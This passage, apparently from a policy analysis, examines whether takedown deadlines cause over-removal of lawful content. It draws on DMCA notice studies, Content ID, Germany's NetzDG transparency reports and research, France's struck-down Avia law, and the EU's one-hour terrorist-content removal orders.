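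Urban and colleagues also read 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, where individuals and small businesses sent most of the complaints themselves. Of these requests, 70.2% were doubtful. One woman had sent more than half of the sample, and most of her requests targeted written comments that she considered defamatory or threatening. Copyright law does not cover defamation or threats. Without her requests, 36.8% were doubtful, still a higher share than among the machine-sent requests to web search.

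The problems in the automated notices were mostly with identifying the works, while those in small rightsholders' notices were mostly with the underlying claim, according to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*, a summary of the researchers' follow-up paper. A platform can find a mismatched title by comparing two names, but it needs legal judgement to see that a complaint about an insult is not a copyright claim. The two samples cover different services and different kinds of work, so they cannot show that people are worse than software at sending notices.

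A single sender also distorted the sample in a 2018 study by Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren, who examined 9,890 web addresses on Israeli sites that senders had asked Google to remove from search. According to a summary by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 66% of the requests concerned damage to reputation rather than copyright, and one abusive sender sent most of those. Among the genuine copyright requests, at least 88% targeted clear infringements and only 5% targeted material that was probably lawful. An average error rate for takedown notices is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who sent them.

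### The dispute over the 2016 study

News reports in 2016 cited the 28.4% figure as showing that almost 30% of all piracy takedown requests were problematic. A blog post defending rightsholders, Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright*, objected that this was untrue because the sample consisted mostly of notices to Google. It also treated Google's funding as a reason to distrust the study.

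The objection about the sample is a fair criticism of the news reports, but Urban and colleagues had warned that notices to Google cannot represent all notices. They had little choice of sample, since no major rightsholder and few platforms make their notices available for study. They also disclosed funding from Google and the Sloan Foundation, and stated that neither funder had directed the work or reviewed the results before publication.

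According to *the takedown project* (2018), the researchers released their coded samples in March 2017 to anyone who accepts certain ethical conditions, and in June they published a response to George Ford's review of the study. The compiler of the list at the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, who worked on removals at Google for years, found that response "very persuasive". Critics who doubt the 28.4% figure can check the coding, although many of the linked pages are gone.

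### What people do with doubtful notices

Most of the 29 services in the 2016 study still had people read the notices. Only nine had automated the work or adopted measures beyond what the Act requires. Nine of the 29 services received fewer than 100 notices in 2013, while the busiest received millions of requests. The services spent most of their reviewing effort on a few hard cases. At one large company, up to fifteen people might review a single difficult request.

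Despite this care, the services removed lawful material. Most told Urban and colleagues that they took content down to avoid liability even if this also removed lawful content on the same page. Four removed everything senders asked them to. One service with a small team sometimes asked a sender to withdraw a notice because the material looked like fair use, but took it down anyway if the sender refused. More time would not have changed the outcome in such a case, because the reviewers had already concluded that the material was probably lawful and removed it for fear of a lawsuit.

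Some other services rejected most takedown requests. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rejected 76% of the 21 it received, and Reddit rejected 62% of 176. Services that depended on a loyal community of users were generally more willing to refuse a request, partly because wrongful removals could drive those users away. The companies interviewed were not a representative sample of the industry, and they were describing their own conduct, but few companies would falsely say that they delete lawful posts.

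Researchers have also tested internet companies by demanding the removal of material they knew to be lawful. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society lists three such tests. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted copies of a famous 19th-century political essay, long out of copyright, through ten Dutch internet providers. It then complained of infringement using different contact details, and seven of the ten removed the essay.

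Researchers at Oxford tried the same thing with John Stuart Mill's 1859 discussion of press freedom, using one British and one American provider. The British provider removed the text without question. The American provider asked for the formal statements the DMCA requires, including the one under penalty of perjury. Two providers are too small a sample to compare the two legal systems, but the American provider's response suggests that even weak formalities can slow a false claimant.

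In India, Rishabh Dara sent companies increasingly unreasonable removal requests and found considerable over-removal, including of content that the requests had not targeted. India's rules at the time required companies to act within 36 hours, so Dara's results are not evidence of what happens without a deadline. The Dutch and British providers in the other two tests worked under national versions of the EU's E-Commerce Directive, which set no limit in hours.

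### From machine-sent notices to Content ID

Copyright complaints were once few enough for people to handle. Google received 1,354 requests to remove search results between 2001 and 2008. In 2012 it received 441,370 notices containing more than 54 million requests, and in 2014 it processed 345 million requests. Rightsholders had hired contractors whose software searched the web for titles and artists' names and generated complaints in bulk. They told Urban and colleagues that they were responding to automation by file-sharing sites, some of which copied material across several domains or kept changing the links to it.

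The 2014 total comes to about eleven requests every second. If each person read 30 an hour, the pace assumed in the previous section, Google would have needed nearly 4,000 people reading for eight hours every day of the year. A longer deadline would not have reduced that number, because a new day's requests would still have arrived every day. When notices arrive faster than the staff can read them, a company has to hire more people, leave notices unread or automate, whatever the deadline.

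The platforms that received the most notices chose to build software that matched claims to content and removed it, sending only doubtful cases to a person. Some not only accepted trusted senders' requests automatically but also let rightsholders delete files directly, without sending a notice. One enforcement contractor could do this at eighteen file-hosting services. As rightsholders pressed for faster removal, some platforms began to answer most requests within minutes, far faster than any deadline legislators later adopted.

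A few platforms went further and checked uploads before anyone complained, although the DMCA does not require them to monitor users. The best-known system is Content ID, which Google developed for YouTube. It compares numerical descriptions of how recordings sound or look, so it can recognise altered copies that an exact hash match would miss, such as a song with a slightly shifted pitch or an added second of silence. The rightsholder sets rules that determine whether YouTube blocks a matching video, leaves it alone, or lets the rightsholder earn money from it.

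Content ID is closer to hash matching than to a classifier, and it is no better at judging context. If a user disputes a match, the rightsholder reviews the dispute first, and an invalid dispute can lead to a copyright strike against the user. After three strikes, YouTube closes the account. But one service argued to Urban and colleagues that filtering can also keep material online, because it lets the rightsholder, the platform and the user negotiate. A platform flooded with automated notices removes nearly everything for fear of liability, which leaves no room for negotiation.

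According to a 2020 report from the French culture ministry, 13% of internet users who had shared other people's audio or video had had an upload blocked. Of those, 58% had challenged the latest block, and 56% of the challenges succeeded. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society quotes these figures from the advocacy organisation Communia. The survey covered platforms in general, so it does not give an error rate for Content ID, and platforms may have accepted some unfounded challenges. Still, these users challenged blocks far more often than the counter-notice figures would suggest.

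Fear of liability was a major reason for filtering. One service that filtered music or video told Urban and colleagues that the DMCA left too much uncertainty and that the risk was "potentially catastrophic". Cost deterred others. Services had heard that Content ID cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and most did not filter at all. All these companies worked under the same Act, yet some had a person read every notice and others let software decide. Their practices varied with the number of notices they received, the legal threats they faced and the money they could spend.

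### Pressure without a fixed deadline

Over-removal can therefore happen without a fixed deadline or a classifier. Companies where people read each notice removed material they thought was probably lawful, and most of the Dutch providers removed an essay in the public domain. Large-scale automation can also happen without a fixed deadline.

The copyright record cannot rule out that a fixed deadline would make a difference, because no service in the 2016 study had one. The requirement to act "expeditiously" also creates some time pressure, since a company that does not know how long it may take has a reason to hurry. Copyright damages are unusually high, so a platform might be more willing to leave up a disputed insult than a disputed song.

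A fixed deadline would probably have affected Google least, since it had already automated, and services with only a few reviewers most. Under the DMCA, a small team can leave a difficult notice until Monday and ask the sender to reconsider, but a 24-hour rule would force it to work over the weekend or remove the material before deciding.

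## From 2017: Germany's 24-hour rule for hate speech

Unlike American copyright law, Germany's NetzDG set a takedown deadline in hours. It came into force in October 2017, and fines became possible on 1 January 2018. The Act limited how long a large social network could take to act on a complaint about any of 22 offences. These were all existing crimes, including incitement to hatred, insult, defamation and the display of Nazi symbols.

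The 24-hour target predates the Act. In 2015, as large numbers of refugees arrived and online abuse of them spread, the justice minister, Heiko Maas, set up a task force with Facebook, Google and Twitter. The companies promised to remove most illegal content within 24 hours of a report. *Germany's NetzDG* (Echikson and Knodt, 2018) describes how the youth-protection organisation jugendschutz.net tested that promise in 2016 and early 2017, using 200 reported items per platform. YouTube removed 82% of them within 24 hours, Facebook 31% and Twitter none. Opponents questioned the test's methods, but Maas used it to justify a law.

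### What the Act required

The Act applied to commercial social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. After a complaint about a post, a network had 24 hours to remove or block it if it was "manifestly unlawful", and generally seven days to decide on anything less clear. Under the Act's official explanation, content is manifestly unlawful if it needs no in-depth examination. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, objects that the explanation never defines where an in-depth examination begins. Reviewers therefore had to decide within 24 hours which deadline applied to a post.

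A network could take longer than seven days if legality depended on a disputed fact, such as whether an accusation was true, and the network asked the poster to respond. It could also take longer if it referred the case to a recognised self-regulatory body. Google and Facebook chose the FSM, an association whose panels of three lawyers give an opinion within seven days.

YouTube hardly used either option. According to Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law*, users and complaint organisations reported 193,131 items on YouTube in the first half of 2023. The company sent 12 of them to a self-regulatory body and did not ask any uploaders to respond. It said most complaints contained too little detail for an uploader to answer.

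The fines of up to €50 million applied only to systemic failure, but companies could not be sure how many mistakes counted as systemic. Echikson and Knodt criticised the government for not defining this more clearly. YouTube's *Stellungnahme im Rahmen der öffentlichen Anhörung des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2019), a statement to a parliamentary committee, asked legislators to state in the Act itself that a single mistake could not bring a fine. In the cost formula used earlier, L was therefore small for any one post, but hard to estimate.

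The critics' main objection was that the Act had no penalty for removing lawful posts. But users could sue, and Echikson and Knodt list four rulings in cases involving Facebook from August and September 2018. Courts in Munich and Offenburg held that the company could not delete posts that were legal in Germany, while courts in Dresden and Frankfurt allowed it to enforce its own stricter rules. So W was not zero either, at least for users willing to go to court.

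The first draft of the Act would also have required networks to stop removed content from reappearing, which requires automated matching on a large platform. Legislators dropped that duty after free-speech groups and the industry argued that it violated EU law. The NetzDG is therefore a better test of a deadline's effect than India's 2026 rules, which combined a short deadline with an order to automate.

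The Digital Services Act is EU law, so it takes precedence over the NetzDG. Google stopped applying the NetzDG to YouTube on 25 August 2023, and Germany repealed most of it in May 2024.

### How much people reported and how much came down

Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report every six months. The table gives the first set of figures, for early 2018, and YouTube's last set.

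| Platform and period | Items or complaints | Removed or blocked | Share of removals made within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, January–June 2018 | 1,704 | 362 (21.2%) | 76.4% |
| YouTube, January–June 2018 | 214,827 | 58,297 (27.1%) | 93.0% |
| Twitter, January–June 2018 | 264,818 | 28,645 (10.8%) | 93.8% or 97.9% |
| Change.org, January–June 2018 | 1,257 | 332 (26.4%) | 92.7% |
| YouTube, January–June 2023 | 193,131 | 30,870 (16.0%) | 88.3%, counting only items judged illegal under the Act |

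Published versions of the 2018 figures differ. For Twitter's speed, Echikson and Knodt give 93.8%, while HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, gives 97.9%. Both give YouTube's total as 241,827, which appears to be 214,827 with two digits swapped. The lower number appears in the Bundesregierung's *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (2021), a federal government answer to questions from members of parliament, and in The Local's *Facebook and Youtube publish figures on usage of ‘hate speech law’* (2018), a press report from the week the figures came out.

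The arithmetic also supports the lower number, 214,827. YouTube's 58,297 removals are 27.1% of that number, which is the rate Echikson and Knodt give, but only 24.1% of 241,827. YouTube told parliament that it received about 465,800 complaints in 2018. Subtracting the 250,957 that the European Audiovisual Observatory reports for the second half of the year leaves almost exactly 214,827.

Later figures show no drift towards removing everything. YouTube removed 27.1% of reported items at the start, 22.7% in the second half of 2020 and 16.0% in early 2023. Twitter's rate rose only from 10.8% to 14.6% by late 2020, when it received 811,469 complaints in six months. If moderators had learned to err towards removal, as Fiala and Husovec thought their students had, these rates should have risen more. But the mix of complaints may also have changed, so the trend is only weak evidence about how careful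 the moderators were.

### Why most complaints failed

YouTube and Twitter users who were already reporting a video or tweet could easily make the report a NetzDG complaint by ticking an extra box. Google says that many of the resulting complaints were off topic or gave no reason. People reported a speech by Angela Merkel about Islam in Germany as hate speech and terrorist content because they thought her policies endangered the country. Others objected to a music video of a naked man coming out of the sea. One person flagged a comment praising "cuddling at home" as a harmful or dangerous act.

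Complaints about insults and defamation caused a different problem. YouTube received 33,529 of them in its last reporting period and removed 5,790 of the items. The person complaining was often not the person insulted, and the company had no way to find out whether the supposed victim minded. Google also argued that few insults are obviously illegal, since German courts sometimes spend years on a case and still disagree.

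Facebook received far fewer complaints because it made them harder to file. The form was not in the menu beside each post. Users had to find a link near the company's legal information, and the form then warned them that false statements could be punishable. Facebook (2018) counted 886 complaints, covering the 1,704 items in the table. Heldt considers it very likely that this procedure broke the Act's requirement that it be easy to recognise. The obstacles to filing also make Facebook's numbers almost useless for judging how a large platform copes with a deadline.

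A high rejection rate shows that a platform does not delete everything that is reported, but it is much weaker evidence that the platform's deletions are correct. Suppose 80 of 100 complaints are nonsense and 20 are at least plausible, but half of the plausible ones concern lawful posts. A platform that deletes all 20 to be safe has a removal rate of only 20%, yet half of its removals are wrong. A more careful platform would delete only the ten unlawful posts. Someone would have to read the deleted posts to tell which kind of platform it was.

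### Why platforms checked their own rules first

A reviewer who received a NetzDG complaint usually checked the post against the platform's own rules first. If the post broke them, the platform deleted it worldwide. Otherwise, the reviewer checked it against German criminal law, and if it broke that law, the platform blocked it only in Germany. Heldt found this order at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, although Echikson and Knodt report that Twitter checked German complaints against the Act's narrower list of offences.

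Checking posts against their own rules first takes platforms less work, because moderators don't need to know German criminal law and one decision applies in every country. Echikson and Knodt suspect that companies also delete content under their own standards to keep those decisions from being subject to fines under the Act.

YouTube came to base almost all of its removals after NetzDG complaints on its own rules. The German federal government lists how many rested on German law alone.

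| YouTube, half-year | Removed or blocked | Blocked only under German law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2018 | 58,297 | 16,176 | 27.7% |
| July–December 2018 | 54,644 | 12,922 | 23.6% |
| January–June 2019 | 71,168 | 12,449 | 17.5% |
| July–December 2019 | 71,907 | 3,751 | 5.2% |
| January–June 2020 | 90,814 | 3,466 | 3.8% |
| July–December 2020 | 73,477 | 1,865 | 2.5% |

The Act may have made little difference, since YouTube would have deleted nearly all of this content anyway if someone had reported it in the ordinary way. Or YouTube's rules may have grown to cover what German law forbids and more. Heldt warned that platforms might widen their rules to cover several countries' definitions of hate speech, and so restrict more speech than any one country requires. The counts fit either explanation, and both could be true.

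YouTube's last report is more revealing because it separates what the company deleted from what it considered criminal. Of the 30,870 items removed in early 2023, YouTube judged 7,000 to be illegal under the Act. It blocked 1,203 of those only in Germany, because they broke German law without clearly breaking YouTube's own rules. The other 5,797 broke both. The remaining 23,870 removed items, 77% of the total, came down after complaints under the Act, although YouTube had not classed them as illegal under it.

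Some of those 23,870 removals probably involved spam or bullying that YouTube bans everywhere, for reasons unrelated to Germany, so not all of them were over-removal. But the report does not show how many, if any, were made under rules that YouTube wrote or stretched to avoid German fines.

### People read the complaints

People working with legal guidance handled most NetzDG complaints. Heldt reports that in 2018 Facebook had about 65 people working on them, YouTube about 100 and Twitter more than 50, and concludes that machines had by no means replaced human reviewers. Facebook's team averaged fewer than five items per person per month, and the company consulted outside lawyers 54 times in the first half-year.

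By 2023 YouTube's team had 77 members, of whom 61 reviewed content. They worked in two shifts, every day of the year. A reviewer who was unsure passed the case to a senior colleague, who could send it to YouTube's lawyers. The lawyers could then consult a specialist law firm. A separate group rechecked roughly 30% of the previous week's decisions.

The 193,131 items come to about 1,070 a day. If each of the 61 reviewers worked five days a week, about 44 were working on an average day, counting both shifts, and each had about 24 items to review, or one every twenty minutes. A long video could take all twenty minutes, and complaints do not arrive evenly, but by this rough estimate the average pace was much slower than one that would force reviewers to delete items unread.

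Twitter was under more pressure. By the same calculation, its staff could have spent about twelve minutes on each complaint in early 2018. If it had kept the same number of staff until late 2020, when complaints had tripled, the average would have fallen to about four minutes.

The argument that a deadline forces companies to automate fails here because it depends on there being more notices than people can read in time, and at YouTube 24 hours was enough for a team of moderate size. This does not show that a one-hour limit for terrorist content is feasible, as Echikson and Knodt suggest it does. With two shifts a day, a complaint that arrives at night can wait until morning under a 24-hour rule, but not under a one-hour rule.

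The deadline was also flexible in practice. Of the 7,000 items that YouTube judged illegal in early 2023, 816 took longer than a day and 35 took longer than a week. Google attributes cases of more than seven days to technical problems, rare languages and the need for outside advice. Even so, in a 2019 statement Google asked parliament to replace the fixed limits with a duty to act "without undue delay". It said that over-removal remained a justified concern and that it took as much care as the short limits allowed. Google had reason to stress its difficulties because it wanted a looser law, but this is still direct testimony that the limits affected how carefully people worked.

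Automation was common outside the complaint procedure. YouTube compared new uploads with hashes of videos it had already removed, and in June 2017 it began using machine learning to flag violent extremism for human review. The German bill was before parliament by then, but the company applied these tools worldwide. In *Interim Reports Show That The Network Enforcement Act Is And Will Remain* (2018), eco, an internet industry association that wanted the law abolished, attributed the growth in deletions to better technology and greater awareness and denied that the Act played any part.

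The official figures cannot settle that dispute because NetzDG reports leave out posts that companies delete before anyone complains. A company that wants fewer complaints can scan for likely hate speech and delete it first. The German government confirmed that the reports gave no ratio of automated removals to removals after a complaint. The reports omit a very large number of removals. In the first half of 2018, Facebook blocked 74 items in Germany for incitement to hatred after NetzDG complaints, while it removed about six million items worldwide under its own hate-speech rules.

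It is also unclear whether people or software made the known mistakes. On the day fines became possible, Twitter and Facebook removed a post about "Muslim hordes" by Beatrix von Storch, a politician from the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). Twitter later suspended the satirical magazine *Titanic* for mocking the post. According to Heldt, platforms did not explain several disputed removals of satire and harmless pictures.

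### Four readings of the same reports

Echikson and Knodt concluded in late 2018 that the Act had produced neither mass deletion nor clear progress against hate speech. They relied mainly on the high rejection rates and the lack of further press reports of dubious removals after the *Titanic* affair. Knodt worked for the Counter Extremism Project, which supported the research and wants platforms to remove more extremist material, although the study describes itself as completely independent. Its evidence is good enough to reject the prediction that platforms would delete reported posts without first assessing them, but as the example of the nervous platform shows, it cannot rule out frequent mistakes in plausible cases.

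Heldt agreed that the numbers did not show the feared wave of deletions, but put more weight on the gaps in the reports, which left too little evidence to judge whether platforms were removing too much. Each company counted differently, Facebook had diverted most of its complaints elsewhere, and no company showed how much of the content it deleted under its own rules was also illegal. Heldt thought the Act had probably made platforms respond faster and employ more specialised reviewers.

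The government's 2020 evaluation found no indication of over-removal and blamed remaining problems on how platforms applied the Act. The legal scholar Martin Eifert, whom the justice ministry had commissioned to write an expert report, had been more cautious. He said that without a comprehensive review of the content, systematic over-removal was "mere speculation". Nobody had done such a review, so the same objection applies to the claim that there was no over-removal.

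Liesching, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, reached the opposite conclusion from the government, in a study that no public or private body had commissioned. They considered using removal rates as a measure, the evidence that had reassured Echikson and Knodt, but left them out of the criteria they finally applied. They looked at five other things:

- the share of removals made under house rules
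- the time between complaint and removal
- the absence of fines for failing to remove content
- whether the Act's safeguards against over-removal worked in practice
- the platforms' own opinions

They found signs of over-removal on these criteria. Their most important argument is that platforms had built over-removal into their terms of service, with broad rules that resembled German criminal law and took priority over it. YouTube's figures for 2020 are consistent with this argument, but confirming it would require evidence of why YouTube wrote each rule.

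Removal speed is similarly ambiguous evidence. If reviewers remove nearly everything within a day, they may be deleting doubtful posts without using the seven days available. In early 2023, YouTube took down within 24 hours 91% of the illegal items that users had reported as insults or defamation, although it described this as an area where few cases are obvious. But reviewers may have removed only the obvious cases and left the doubtful ones up, which would produce the same figure. The absence of fines is just as hard to interpret. A regulator may impose none because platforms delete too much, because they comply well, or because it isn't looking very hard.

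Liesching and colleagues also concluded that the Act had no direct, significant regulatory effect. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a finding that the Act caused over-removal, unless it did so indirectly, through platforms' house rules.

### Did the Act change what people saw?

Economists have tried to measure the Act's effects without relying on the companies' reports. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) collected all available tweets containing the word "refugee" and scored each with Perspective, a Google classifier whose toxicity score roughly estimates the share of people who would find a text offensive or disrespectful. They compared users who had posted toxic tweets before the Act with users who hadn't. If the Act led Twitter to moderate more strictly, the first group should have changed more.

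Average toxicity fell by 19% among the quarter of users whose earlier tweets were most toxic, and by about 5% among followers of the AfD on Twitter. The 5% figure may be more reliable because it comes from users selected by whom they follow. Users selected for unusually toxic past tweets will tend to look milder later even if nothing happens to them.

A more serious limit is that the analysis cannot show whether Twitter removed too much. Twitter's archive contained only tweets that still existed, so the researchers never saw the deleted ones. As they acknowledge, toxicity could have fallen because Twitter removed hateful tweets or because users wrote fewer of them. A high toxicity score also does not mean that a tweet was illegal. Deleting thousands of rude but lawful tweets about refugees would have made the remaining tweets look less toxic, just as deleting only illegal ones would.

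Jiménez Durán and colleagues looked for signs that people had become afraid to speak. Users talked less about rape, terrorism and Nazi comparisons in tweets about refugees, but they did not withdraw from controversial political subjects or talk more about censorship. This is mildly reassuring, but the analysis would not detect the loss of individual lawful posts if other people kept discussing the same subjects.

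An earlier study by Andres and Slivko (2021) compared right-wing Twitter users in Germany with similar users in Austria, which did not yet have a 24-hour rule. German followers of the AfD became less toxic relative to the Austrians. The two designs have different weaknesses. If Twitter tightened its rules worldwide at about the same time, the result could look like an effect of the Act in a comparison within Germany, but less so in a comparison with Austria, where users would be affected too. If Twitter moderated all German-language tweets more strictly because of the Act, the comparison with Austria would understate the Act's effect. Since both studies found a decline, it is more likely that the Act had some effect.

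Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that the Act raised the number of unique users of the platforms it covered by 8.1%. They compared web traffic to those platforms with traffic to other platforms, in Germany and in other Western countries. Perhaps more people joined in because there was less abuse. This suggests that a platform may lose less business from strict moderation than W in the cost formula implies, and may even gain some.

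They also found that attacks on refugees fell more after the Act in towns where the AfD had more Facebook followers per head. They estimated that a town one standard deviation above average in followers per head had about 1% fewer attacks than it would have had without the Act. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and surveys showed no improvement in attitudes towards refugees, so the Act may have worked by making attacks harder to organise. In a separate comparison with a weighted mix of 21 other countries, they estimated that the Act reduced hate crimes of all kinds by roughly 250 a year.

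These results count against the view that the Act changed almost nothing. Counts of NetzDG complaints may not capture the Act's main effect if companies enforced their own rules more strictly or users became more careful. But none of the estimates isolates the effect of the deadline. The 24-hour limit was introduced along with the threat of fines, new complaint forms, dedicated staff and heavy publicity, any of which could have produced the change.

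### Deleted comments in Germany and Sweden

Critics of the Act often cite a 2024 study by the Future of Free Speech, a think tank, which found that 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments in its German sample were legal. If that were the error rate for moderation under the NetzDG, it would be strong evidence against the Act.

But the study also found that 94.6% of deleted comments were legal in Sweden, which had no comparable 24-hour law. The German figure is about five percentage points higher, as critics would expect, but national differences in what counts as a crime or in the pages sampled could also explain a gap of that size.

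It is also unclear whether Facebook, the page owners or the commenters deleted the comments, because all three kinds of deletion look the same to an outsider. A newspaper that deletes insults and advertisements from its Facebook page does not do so because Facebook faces fines.

A figure like 99.7% is even less surprising because so few comments are illegal. If at most 0.9% of comments are illegal, as mentioned earlier, more than 99% of comments deleted at random would be legal. To show that the Act caused over-removal, researchers would need a sample of comments that Facebook itself had deleted after a legal complaint, along with similar complaints from a country without a deadline.

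## From 2018: orders to remove or block within an hour or less

Germany gave platforms a day to decide whether a private complaint was right. In September 2018, the European Commission proposed requiring platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour of a public authority's order. While EU legislators were still negotiating, France tried to put a similar limit into national law.

### France's Avia law

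The French parliament adopted the Avia law, named after its main sponsor, Laetitia Avia, in May 2020. Large platforms and search engines would have had to remove hate speech and other manifestly unlawful content within 24 hours of a private report. Hosts and publishers would have had to remove terrorist or child sexual abuse material within one hour of an official request. Officials could already request such removals and have internet providers block the page if a host ignored the request for 24 hours. The Avia law would have added a penalty of a year in prison and a €250,000 fine.

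More than 60 senators referred the law to the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French legislation before it takes effect. In June 2020 the Council struck down both duties. In *French law on illegal content online ruled unconstitutional*, Patrick Breyer published an English translation of the decision and predicted that courts might annul the EU proposal for the same reasons.

The Council objected to the one-hour duty because officials alone would have judged whether content was illegal, even where this was not obvious. A host that disagreed could appeal, but no court could rule within an hour, so the host would have had to remove the content before a judge checked the officials' decision. The objections did not concern software or hasty reading by a platform's staff.

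The Council objected that the 24-hour duty would have required a platform to check every report, however many arrived, against a long list of offences, some of them technical or dependent on context. It called 24 hours "extremely short" for this, given how many unfounded reports might come in. Each failure, including the first, would have carried a fine of €250,000, with no clear exemption for a platform that received many reports at once. The Council concluded that these rules could only encourage platforms to remove reported posts whether or not they were manifestly unlawful.

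The Council's prediction was about a law that never took effect. By then, German platforms had worked under a 24-hour limit for two years and had rejected most complaints. Their record is weak evidence that the Council was wrong, because German fines applied only to systemic failure, whereas the Avia law would have allowed a fine of up to €250,000 for a single post.

France's human rights commission had also warned that algorithms and poorly trained moderators would judge legality in place of courts, according to the Library of Congress' *France* (2020). The Council reasoned that the short deadline and high fines would themselves lead to over-removal, and did not use the commission's argument.

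### How the EU's one-hour rule works

The EU adopted its Terrorist Content Online Regulation in 2021, and it has applied since June 2022. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied it at the Commission's request. FRA's *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026) explains the law and reports how officials, companies and outside experts have experienced it.

If a Spanish authority finds a video that it considers terrorist propaganda on a site based in Ireland, it can send the site a removal order explaining why. The authority must explain the procedure at least 12 hours before its first order to the site, except in an emergency. Once the order arrives, the site has one hour to delete the video or block it throughout the EU. The site can delay if the order contains obvious errors or a technical problem prevents removal, but not because it thinks the video is lawful.

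Any review of the video's legality comes afterwards. The Spanish authority must notify its Irish counterpart, which can cancel the order if it seriously or manifestly violates the regulation or fundamental rights. The Irish authority must check this if the site or the uploader asks, and may do so otherwise. The site and the uploader can also go to court in Spain.

Most of the authorities that issue orders are police or intelligence agencies, but Slovenia allows only one court to issue them. The definition of terrorist content covers incitement, threats, recruitment, instructions for making weapons, and material that indirectly encourages attacks by glorifying past ones. It excludes journalism, research, education and art. Most of the experts FRA interviewed, including most of the officials, thought the definition needed to be clearer, and many said glorification was the hardest part to apply.

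French courts accepted these rules even though they share features that the Constitutional Council had criticised in 2020. In August 2022, the Council's *Décision n° 2022-841 DC du 13 août 2022* (2022) upheld provisions that adapt French law to the regulation. Nearly three years later, the Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court, rejected a challenge to the French decree from six organisations, which had objected to the one-hour limit among other things. It held that the authority issuing orders need not be independent of the government, and that EU law does not always require an appeal to suspend a decision. One of the six organisations reports in EDRi's *French Administrative Supreme Court illegitimately buries the debate over internet censorship law* (2025) that the court also refused to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

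Under the regulation, an authority can also declare a company "exposed to terrorist content", for instance after it receives two or more orders in twelve months. The company must then take "specific measures" to keep such content off its service. It chooses the measures, which can include automated detection with human oversight. Authorities may not require a company to monitor everything its users post, but several of FRA's interviewees doubted that a company could achieve the expected results without such monitoring.

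Authorities have applied this rule very differently. Germany's regulator designated the audio platform SoundCloud in 2023 after two orders. Ireland's regulator designated four much larger services in late 2024, when Instagram had received 23 orders, Facebook 33, X 43 and TikTok 191. It is too early to tell whether these designations led to more automated removals. The Irish duties took effect only in 2025, after FRA had finished most of its interviews.

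### Few orders, many referrals

Authorities have used the one-hour power sparingly. In its February 2024 implementation report, the European Commission counted at least 349 orders by the end of 2023. Dutch authorities issued about 330 in 2024 and 2025, and companies obeyed almost all of them in time. Officials from several countries told FRA that nearly 90% of orders led to removal and that companies mostly met the deadline. Some companies were between 15 minutes and a couple of days late. Some officials regarded up to 24 hours as acceptable, so they evidently did not think every item was urgent enough to justify a one-hour limit.

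There was fewer than one order a day across the whole EU in 2023, too few to be a reason to automate. Each order also identifies the content, so a company doesn't need a classifier to find or judge it. But the company does need someone on duty at all times. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes more than four full-time employees working 40 hours each, even if no order ever arrives. A large platform already has people working around the clock. A representative of one company told FRA that a start-up with one or two people is very unlikely to manage a deadline under 24 hours.

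Some experts said that authorities gather material over time and then send many orders at once, each with the same one-hour limit. The company then has too many orders for the time available, like the ten reviewers in the earlier example. Batching also weakens the case for such a short limit, because the authority may have known about some of the content for much longer than an hour.

Authorities send referrals far more often than removal orders. A referral is a request that a company check content against its own terms of service. It has no legal deadline, and the company can decline to act. In 2023, national authorities sent 35,164 referrals through the shared European system and 329 removal orders. Many officials preferred referrals because they took less work than orders, which need a statement of reasons and sometimes another body's approval. Companies usually acted on referrals within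 a day.

But the power to order removal within an hour may affect how companies handle referrals. A company that declines a referral may receive an order, and a second order within a year may lead to specific measures. Several officials told FRA that companies had become more responsive to referrals since the regulation took effect, and one described this as the regulation's aim. An outside expert said that the threat of formal orders had created "a lot more 'voluntariness'".

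If that is right, the regulation may affect what stays online mostly through removals that no deadline covers. These count as terms-of-service removals, like most of YouTube's removals after complaints under the NetzDG. The safeguards for orders, including the right to have another country's authority check them, do not apply, and the regulation does not require authorities to publish how many referrals they send. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many lawful posts the companies removed this way, or how many they would have removed without the regulation.

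### Who checks the order?

FRA's staff interviewed 62 experts from companies, universities, civil society and the authorities that apply the regulation between July 2024 and January 2025. All spoke anonymously, which probably made officials and employees more candid but prevents outsiders from checking their accounts. Some of the most relevant companies refused to take part, so FRA's evidence about company practice comes partly from outside experts with experience of content moderation. FRA did not examine a sample of removed posts and does not claim that its interviewees were representative, so the interviews can help explain how mistakes might happen but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

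Companies seem to rarely question an order before obeying it. One company said it always removes the content first and reviews it later. Another, which had not yet received an order, said it would tend to trust the authority's assessment, as it does with government requests generally. Some large platforms try to assess the content within the hour. One of them often needs to ask the authority to explain its reasoning, but usually has to remove the content before getting an answer.

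A longer deadline would help the last of these companies more than the first two. But even that company might not benefit much, because the regulation gives it no right to refuse an order on the ground that the content is lawful. FRA recommends letting companies with a justified concern challenge an order before they remove the content. This would change the result more directly than a few extra hours.

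The check by a second authority also depends on trust. Some officials said they would review every order from abroad, but others assumed they should do so only on request. One admitted, "I don't always open the file to see the content." An outside expert pointed out that authorities may expect the platform to catch mistakes while the platform defers to the authorities' expertise.

Officials answered that they order removals only in clear cases. Some said the vague definition made them more cautious, because they wanted their orders to hold up in court. FRA's findings are consistent with this. None of the officials it interviewed knew of an order that a second authority had cancelled, and it found no court challenge to an order anywhere in the EU by the end of 2024.

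But uploaders may also have stayed silent because they didn't know they could object. Companies don't have to give the reasons for a removal unless the uploader asks, and authorities can tell them to keep the removal secret for a time. A user might also have to sue in a foreign country over a post that will no longer matter by the time the court rules. The lack of challenges is therefore weak evidence that the removals were correct, as is the tiny number of counter-notices under American copyright law.

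### Automated tools and uneven effects

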